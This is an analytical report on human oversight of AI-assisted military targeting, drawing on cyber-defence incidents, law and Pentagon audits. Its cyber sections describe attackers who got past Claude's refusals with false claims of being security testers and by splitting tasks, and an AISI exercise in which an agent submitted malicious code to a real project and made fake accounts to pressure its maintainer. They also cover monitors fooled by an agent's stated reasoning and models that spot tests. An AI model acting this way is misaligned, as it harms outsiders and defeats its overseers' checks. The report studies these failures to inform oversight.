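Once a drone steers itself by camera, the enemy has a reason to fool it. Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise the bombers as aircraft. Developers can retrain a model on pictures of bombers with tyres, as they did for tanks in snow, but only after someone notices the failure. Pilots who steer by eye would probably not need retraining.

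### More checking or more strikes

Airwars' figures, with CSIS's for the later part of the Iran campaign, show how much the pace has varied:

| Campaign | Targets struck per day |
|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | about 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | just under 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days | about 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,600 on the first day, 280 later that week |
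| United States in Iran, 2026 | over 1,000 on the first day, 300–500 after day ten |

Armed forces count targets differently, and one target can take several strikes, so only large differences in the figures mean much. Central Command, which already had Maven in 2024, ran the American campaigns in both Yemen and Iran. It struck fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen and hundreds a day in Iran. Maven makes a high pace possible, but commanders and their political leaders decide whether to strike at that pace.

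Most of the evidence suggests that militaries in Iran and Gaza used the added speed to carry out more strikes. There are some signs of checking in Iran, including the extra analysts. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the pace of strikes fell after day ten partly because staff needed time to identify and validate new targets, though crews also needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance. In Somalia, strikes multiplied, but the rules had changed first, and the software barely worked for part of that time. In Ukraine, the drone software has mainly produced more hits per drone.

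A rise in strikes does not prove that staff did less checking overall. Suppose a headquarters used to spend two hours checking each of 50 targets a day and now spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000. Its staff now do two and a half times as much checking in total, but spend an eighth as long on each target. To measure how checking changed, researchers would need review times from before and after armed forces adopted the software, and no armed force has released them for any of these wars.

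Targeting in Iran may not have needed to be so fast. An Axios report cited by O'Connor says that by July Cooper had told officials in Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", but the fighting was still going on in November. A headquarters that runs out of targets before the war ends could have spent longer on many of them, though speed may have mattered for the launchers and air defences that threatened American forces in the first days.

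### What secrecy leaves unknown

Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria is classified, and it can be impossible to find out whether even a single strike used it. In February 2024 American aircraft hit more than 85 targets there, and Moore said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the operation had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI's role, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of the 85 Moore had described.

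That reply fits badly with a common argument for these systems. Supporters told Manson that a digital platform makes targeting easier to audit, because it tags its data and lets headquarters see what operators are doing. The platform may well store what an auditor needs, but if the military cannot link a known death to a strike and then to the software's part in it, nobody is yet using the records to audit strikes in this way.

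Official casualty counts also arrive late. The Pentagon did not accept until August 2026 that two of its 2025 strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If official figures for Iran take as long, they would not appear before mid-2027, after many more headquarters have adopted Maven.

Secrecy may not be the only obstacle, because armed forces may also not be assessing the effects of AI-assisted operations. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that those that don't can't say whether their tools "are making things better or worse". They could start by recording, in the file on every strike, whether software suggested the target, how long a person reviewed it, and what remained at the site afterwards. The military could learn from these records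 without making them public.

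## Records from cyber defence

Computer networks keep the kind of records that armed forces have not released. Logs can show when an alert appeared, who closed it and how long that took, so investigators can often reconstruct a break-in almost minute by minute.

Network defence is also the civilian work that most resembles combat. Intruders watch how the defenders react and change their methods in response. The evidence is incomplete, because an intruder using a stolen password leaves much the same login record as its owner, and someone copying files at three in the morning may be stealing them or fixing a fault. Defenders sometimes have only minutes to respond.

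### How fast intruders move

Three recent incidents give an idea of the pace of cyber operations. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's own report. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents in one of its cyber exercises were acting against real outsiders. Its *Incident Report* describes how AISI stopped them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation carried out mostly by AI.

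| Incident | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | First infected computer | Theft | About five months |
| Binance | Control of two wallet developers' systems | Theft | Nine days |
| Binance | Start of the theft | Loss of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets | Four minutes |
| Spying campaign (example) | First scan of a target | Exploring the inside of its network | One to four hours |
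| AISI exercise | Agents' first action against outsiders | Security alert | Up to three days |
| AISI exercise | Alert | All runs stopped and machines isolated | Within an hour |

These cases are unusual, so they do not give a typical time, but they show that one intrusion can be slow for months and then very fast. An investigator can compare logs and interview staff in nine days but not in four minutes, so a defence against the last step has to be in place beforehand, such as software that holds any unusually large withdrawal. People could still have limited the damage afterwards, because the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

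### What software can do without asking

Security teams let software start some responses before an analyst has looked at the alert. The cost of a false alarm depends on the response:

| Automatic response | Cost if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | One person stops work | Reconnect it, in minutes |
| Isolate a shared server | Everyone who depends on it stops work | Reconnect it and check that no data were lost, often in hours |
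| Lock an account | One person cannot log in, or an automatic job such as a backup fails | Confirm the owner's identity and unlock it |
| Block an internet address | Customers or suppliers who share the address lose access | Delete the rule |
| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Its local files and the evidence of the intrusion are gone | Restore whatever the team had backed up |

A short rule shows when it makes sense to act at once. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the damage that acting immediately prevents compared with waiting for an analyst, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better on average if

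*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the earlier worked example with decoys, about one alert in eight was real, so automatic action is worthwhile only if responding to a real alert prevents about seven times as much damage as a false alarm causes. Isolating a laptop easily meets that threshold, because a false alarm loses someone an hour's work and a real intruder might reach the payroll, but shutting down a hospital's records system might not. *D* also depends on how quickly analysts respond. If an analyst checks every alert within two minutes, software that acts two minutes sooner prevents little extra damage.

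Reversibility keeps *C* low, because the cost of a mistake stops growing when somebody corrects it. It also gives the team evidence about *p*. An employee whose account has just locked rings the help desk, so after 1,000 automatic lockouts the team has a fair idea of how many were wrong. It can then decide whether to let the software act in more cases. An irreversible action offers no such cheap way to learn. This is why a team can reasonably delegate reversible actions first, on weaker evidence than it would need for the others. (The help desk is no use for counting missed attacks, since intruders do not ring in to report that nobody has locked them out.)

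Reversing an action does not always undo its effects. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals as an immediate precaution, according to its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) reported a week later that the company was still aiming to restore withdrawals of six cryptocurrencies on 13 November. Restoring them then would not help customers who had needed that money during the two weeks.

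A faulty rule that isolates one laptop is a nuisance, but if it isolates 5,000 laptops at once, it can close a company for a day, possibly along with the help desk that would have reported the fault. An attacker may want to cause this kind of disruption. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone with a list of user names can lock out a whole department.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

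Attackers also have to choose what to delegate to AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

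People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of what data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. In one example, 1 to 4 hours of AI work needed 2 to 10 minutes of a person's time, and in another, 2 to 6 hours needed 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one operator could in principle supervise 18 to 30 intrusions at once, so defenders can no longer count on such a group being short of staff.

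The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is rough. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pace of requests, and there is no obvious unit for measuring "tactical work". Measured by time, people's share in the two examples was only 3 to 5 per cent. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work that people did elsewhere is not counted, and the AI's true share may have been smaller.

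Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Newer models may do this less. A false result did the attackers little harm, because a failed password wasted only one attempt. They could therefore tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a list of targets for air strikes.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got round that training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. The safeguard depended on the information the model had about its situation, and the operators controlled most of it.

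### The Binance theft

In June 2026 an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection and promptly replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, which appears to have contained the infection on that computer. However, the attackers had already obtained information including the engineer's duties and the names of colleagues.

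The attackers then approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fictitious company and held several rounds of interviews, including one on video with a supposed chief executive. After the interviews, they asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

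Constantin does not say what the AI tool had permission to do, or whether the attackers tricked it or used it as an employee would. Binance calls its findings preliminary and has withheld some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*. The theft might have succeeded without the tool, since the attackers had spent five months preparing and already had malware on an employee's machine.

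If an assistant can reach systems that its user cannot, anyone who takes over the user's computer gains that access too. A login for Maven would be similarly valuable to an attacker. Even an assistant that resists every instruction planted in text could still follow commands from a thief who is logged in as its user.

The losses from the theft were partly reversible. By 3 November the company and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45 per cent of the total. Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets from its own funds.

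### An agent that attacked a real project

Unlike those two cases, in which outsiders misused an AI system, AISI's incident involved no misuse. AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network and ran the exercise 122 times. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

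Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

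AISI neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The technical work behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the people it was targeting were real. The model had described them as "personas", part of the simulation. The researchers took the notes in which the model had summarised its progress just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected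 with the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs where its notes contained all 16 statements. Yet once the notes contained about four of the statements, it usually answered correctly, when the researchers stopped and asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

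A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had far more effect than the facts, but the model still went ahead in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might have more effect than in a set of notes.

Quizzing a model on its rules of engagement is a poor test of whether it will follow them during a long task. Accurate information about who is a bystander does not restrain the model, and a written prohibition restrains it unreliably. Blocking the connection at the network level works whatever the model concludes about its situation. AISI is now building detailed network controls into its exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

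Monitoring can fail if it relies on the agent's stated reasons. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. At AISI, an alarm that did not depend on the model's explanation exposed the agent by detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

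### Other models in the same position

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises, several times each, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
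| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but usually for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack where that is easier. Opus 5.5 usually gave a better reason for stopping, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from restraint and how much from skill at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly stated that the responses it was getting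 were fake.

A model's good behaviour gives an officer little reassurance if the model was treating the situation as observed. An officer also can't excuse an attack on the grounds that the model was treating the situation as unreal.

### Measuring an AI-assisted search

An incident report can show how quickly a team reacted, but not how many attacks it missed or how many false alarms it handled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records that comes closer to showing these. The company wanted to know whether its models had entered real systems during cyber tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

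It first used an AI agent to help search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. Staff later found a fourth while assembling records for outside reviewers. It was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, from tests that turned out to have internet access. The software missed this incident because it had never examined those transcripts, not because it had misjudged them.

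Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, leaving 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to review these at one minute each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This saved an impressive amount of labour, but four known cases give only weak evidence of how many attacks such a search misses. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Such incidents were also very rare, at four in 481 million transcripts, so even an excellent reviewer could raise many false alarms for each real case. Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude models, which might share its blind spots.

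To compare a security team's work with and without AI, researchers would need to plant a known number of intrusions among ordinary activity, then record the alerts, the missed intrusions and the time taken. A company can do this fairly cheaply on its own network.

### How far this applies to the use of force

The findings about authority probably transfer best to military use, because they concern how models behave once they have a task and the means to act, and armed forces use models from the same families. Järviniemi and colleagues caution, however, that they tested only cybersecurity exercises. A system that merely recommends targets cannot create fake accounts or fire anything, so the results matter most for agents with permission to act, such as those the US Army wants for its networks.

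The case for rapid automatic response applies much less well to military strikes. A defender who isolates a laptop is acting on the organisation's own equipment, and a colleague affected by a mistake can call to report it. A strike affects people outside the organisation. The closest cyber equivalent would be to attack the computer that an intrusion seems to come from, which may belong to another victim. Binance could replace most of the missing assets with its own money, but no one could do anything comparable for the families in Minab.

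Some military actions resemble isolating a laptop. Software can warn an aircrew, turn a sensor towards a doubtful vehicle, or put a hold on a target until someone checks a newer image. A wrong hold causes delay and may let a launcher drive away, but staff can lift it. Under the same rule as for laptops, a headquarters could let software place holds long before letting it remove them.

The distinction does not help a ship's crew facing a possible missile, because firing and waiting are both irreversible and both *C* and *D* are measured in lives. The decision then depends on *p*, the chance that the track is really a missile, and the enemy may be trying to distort it.

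Feedback on mistakes is also slower for military strikes than for cyber defence. A security team hears about a false lockout within minutes from the person locked out, while an official statement on a mistaken strike can take months.

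## What laws, military rules and audits require of human oversight

When armed forces use AI to recommend targets, decades-old legal duties apply, as do newer policies written mostly for autonomous weapons or military AI in general.

### The duty to verify a target

The central legal duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military, in its law-of-war manual, accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

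"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty depends on how much time there is for review. A ship's crew with nine seconds can do little more than look at the track and listen for a friendly signal. The law requires more of a headquarters planning the first day of a war, because it has time to compare satellite images and look at a public map.

The harder case is a headquarters that has time but uses it to process more targets. In an eight-hour day, 20 analysts could spend 48 minutes on each of 200 targets, or just under ten minutes on each of 1,000. The word "feasible" leaves unclear whether a commander can cite the larger workload as a circumstance or is responsible for having chosen it.

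The duty to cancel is also a problem for drones that finish an attack by themselves after jamming, as in Ukraine, because their pilots have to do all their checking before locking on to a target.

### Standards for weapons and for AI in general

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It says these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many of them before development and again before deployment. The United States has told other governments that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A person can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without controlling each shot.

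Britain and NATO use similarly flexible wording. So do the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which cover all its AI, and a declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed.

| Text | Operative words | Does it reach software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | "do everything feasible to verify" | Yes, through the people who use it |
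| Directive 3000.09 (revised 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No |
| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes |
| British defence AI policy (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Not these words, which concern weapons that select and attack targets |
| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes |
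| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | "exercise appropriate care" | Yes |

In the United States, the biggest policy change of 2026 was a strategy that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued in January. The strategy's main demands were an "AI first" force and AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

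The directive's definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

International agreement weakened in the same year. At a February summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. The UN talks on a possible treaty concern autonomous weapons, so even if they succeed, the treaty might not cover software that recommends targets.

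### The gap around decision-support systems

The "No" in the table is the subject of *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that decision support systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers assume that a system that only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, such a system narrows the options before the person sees them.

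The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. This includes a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but not one that picks 1,000 sites out of 10,000 for a commander to approve with a click each, even if the commander never rejects a site. Software can therefore do nearly all of the choosing without coming under the directive.

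The memo also lists ways such software could go wrong even without an attack. A system rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to prefer low-value targets that are easy to confirm. A system that tends to tell users what they want to hear might play down expected civilian casualties. Researchers have seen this kind of behaviour in experiments with advanced models, though the memo gives no case from a real operation.

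Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. For each engagement, one named person would be accountable for relying on the AI. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process, and the system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they do weapons. They also want more testing and stricter purchasing standards. In the defence act for 2026, Congress has already told a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models.

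The review requirement would take a lot of staff time, which may be its main effect. If staff spent five minutes per target at each of four stages, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 333 staff hours, or almost 17 hours for a team of 20. A headquarters would have to add people, strike fewer targets or start later.

The reasoning record looks less dependable, because Claude Mythos 5 wrote down mistaken reasons during its attack in AISI's exercise. An investigator would want to read such a record but should check it against what the system did.

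### The case that existing law is enough

Others can reply that the law already covers these systems because it regulates the people who attack, whatever tools they use. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) applies the duty of precaution to planners, who choose which datasets a platform like Maven draws on and can have it flag old data. Bo argues that configuring the platform badly, feeding it outdated information, or accepting its recommendation without checking it against another source is itself a breach of that duty.

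Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish. They remain liable even if a computer drew up the target list.

This approach has the advantage of not going out of date when the software changes. But it works mostly after the harm is done, and it is weakest when many people each make a small mistake. Bo notes that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime. A gross failure to verify a target can help prove the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor needs, but an officer who spent a minute on a plausible entry may have shown none of these.

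Bo also warns that investigators may struggle to trace how an AI system reached its recommendation. Existing law therefore works much better if armed forces keep the logs that Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for. The two sides disagree about whether a new rule is necessary, but both need these logs.

Legality is also only part of the decision. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser says whether to carry it out. A lawful strike on a senior commander in a crowded district might still split a coalition or turn local people against it, and Article 57 doesn't set out how to weigh those risks.

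### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's general AI principles do apply to decision-support systems. Its programme for putting them into practice is called Responsible AI. The programme is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy, and to speed up their adoption by making people less hesitant to use them. A 2022 plan broke the work into 64 tasks.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the armed services under it, and asked each about one AI project. At least three of the projects involved weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these answers:

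| What respondents reported about their project | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their organisation had set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| It had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Their office had identified operational risks | 6 |
| No requirement for the project matched the Responsible AI principles | 4 |

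The last row is the most worrying, because without such a requirement a project's testers have nothing to test against. The row on risks is harder to interpret, because an office that identified no risks may run a harmless system or may not have looked for them.

Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, a total that officials thought was too low. GAO cautions against generalising from the ten. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the war with Iran and the rapid spread of Maven.

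The findings on the central office are firmer because they come from officials and internal documents. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan were still unfinished.

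The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting how often it should meet. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four organisations said collaboration would have helped with problems they had in those months. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much targeting work happens. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

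The plan leaves most of the work to the armed services, so the three staff do not have to supervise 378 projects themselves. A service with its own good safety team might manage well without them. But the services that reported trouble were asking for the kind of help that the council and the division exist to give.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It has since become harder to see who is in charge. In November the department's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two most senior posts on its website. Spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

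### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission has no power to write legislation, so the hearing could document the problem but not order anyone to release review times.

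The testimony is only expert opinion, but the laboratory experiments described earlier support its central claim. They also suggest that approval can give people real control when they are able to check the advice.

### The dispute over Claude

A supplier can try to set its own limits by contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following timeline from a court opinion. In January, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk.

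The Pentagon mainly argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations its software may support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model's safeguards. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might disable its software.

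Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the two restrictions by arguing that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the Pentagon made its two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California set aside one designation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the broader law. The dissenting judge thought Congress had not meant that law to cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit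 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have replaced Claude in Maven. In September Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and had moved all the Maven work months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. He also said it was a mistake to have depended on a single model, which is a sound point regardless of who is right about the contract.

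Michael is a party to the dispute, and popularity and speed don't measure accuracy. Whatever staff had learned about when to doubt Claude may also apply poorly to its replacements, which will make different mistakes.

The dispute had little to do with target recommendations, because Anthropic's two restrictions allowed staff to use Claude in Maven, where a person approves each strike. Its refusal would not have changed how carefully anyone checked the target list for Iran. But under "any lawful use", the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, so it matters much more whether anyone enforces them.

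### Binding limits, flexible standards or speed

Supporters of binding limits distrust words like "appropriate", because a commander in a hurry can nearly always argue that a quick look was appropriate. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have long campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, the equivalent would be a fixed requirement. For example, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a review at every stage, and one commentary on the Iran war demanded a compulsory pause after grave civilian harm.

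A fixed requirement can also help an enemy who learns of it. If a headquarters may strike only when it has an image less than six hours old, a launcher crew that moves every three hours will often be gone before the strike. A minimum review time that suits a planning staff could delay a ship's defences long enough for the ship to be sunk. These are good reasons for the flexible standards that the United States, Britain and NATO prefer, but it is very hard to show that anybody has broken such standards.

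The third camp thinks that delay is the greater danger. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House had an adversary's progress in mind. This camp can also cite Minab, where replacing the outdated target database sooner might have saved the school, although a military can repair its data quickly without also approving strikes quickly.

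Summers tries to combine the second and third positions. He accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants them to redesign it, using AI to improve the checking. He also wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. That is attractive, but governments that could not agree on general principles in A Coruña may find it even harder to agree on a specific list.

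The camps disagree less once the time available for a decision is taken into account. Fixed minimum checks make most sense for planned targets, where the attacker chooses the timetable and can wait. Flexible standards suit missile defence, where the incoming missile determines how much time there is. Mobile launchers fall in between, and the camps would still disagree there about how many wrong strikes a commander should risk to stop one launcher from firing.

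### What a written rule can show

A rule records what a force has told its people to do, and an inspector can compare their conduct with it. But the rule cannot show what they did, since even a hasty signature satisfies a rule that requires human approval.

A rule that requires a system to record the time of each decision is much easier to check than one that requires "careful" review, because it produces figures. If the log shows that one officer approved 90 targets in an hour, the officer spent at most 40 seconds on each, on average. But time records are better evidence of haste than of care, because a file can stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it.

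GAO's survey found that nine organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but it also did not count how many projects those bodies had stopped or changed. Outsiders are still trying to get the basic facts. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians.

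An inspector also needs to know what happened after a strike. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more targeting. If approval logs are complete but the harm is not recorded, an inspector could confirm that staff followed every step and still not know how many targets were wrong.

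## Team designs and the evidence that they work

To correct a machine's errors, a person reviewing its recommendations needs time, information from outside the machine, skill, authority to reject them, and a way to learn of past errors. Each was missing in at least one of the cases described earlier.

| What the reviewer needs | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Time | An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender |
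| Independent information | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw little of the wider air picture |
| Skill | Patriot crews had learned set drills, with little practice in questioning the system |
| Authority to refuse | An intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade |
| A way to learn of past errors | An analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the commanders |

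One of these cannot easily make up for another. For example, an analyst who has ten minutes to spare but can see only the picture the software has already labelled will mostly look at it for longer.

### More time, and judging first

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people predicted students' performance with advice from an AI system described to them as 85 per cent accurate. The researchers reversed some of the system's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48 per cent of these wrong predictions when they had ten seconds per question and 67 per cent when they had 25. They rejected about 10 per cent of the other predictions at either speed, so the extra time made them more selective.

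Having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's recommendation can help too. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups. All read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half the recommendations contained an error written to sound plausible.

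| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answers with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

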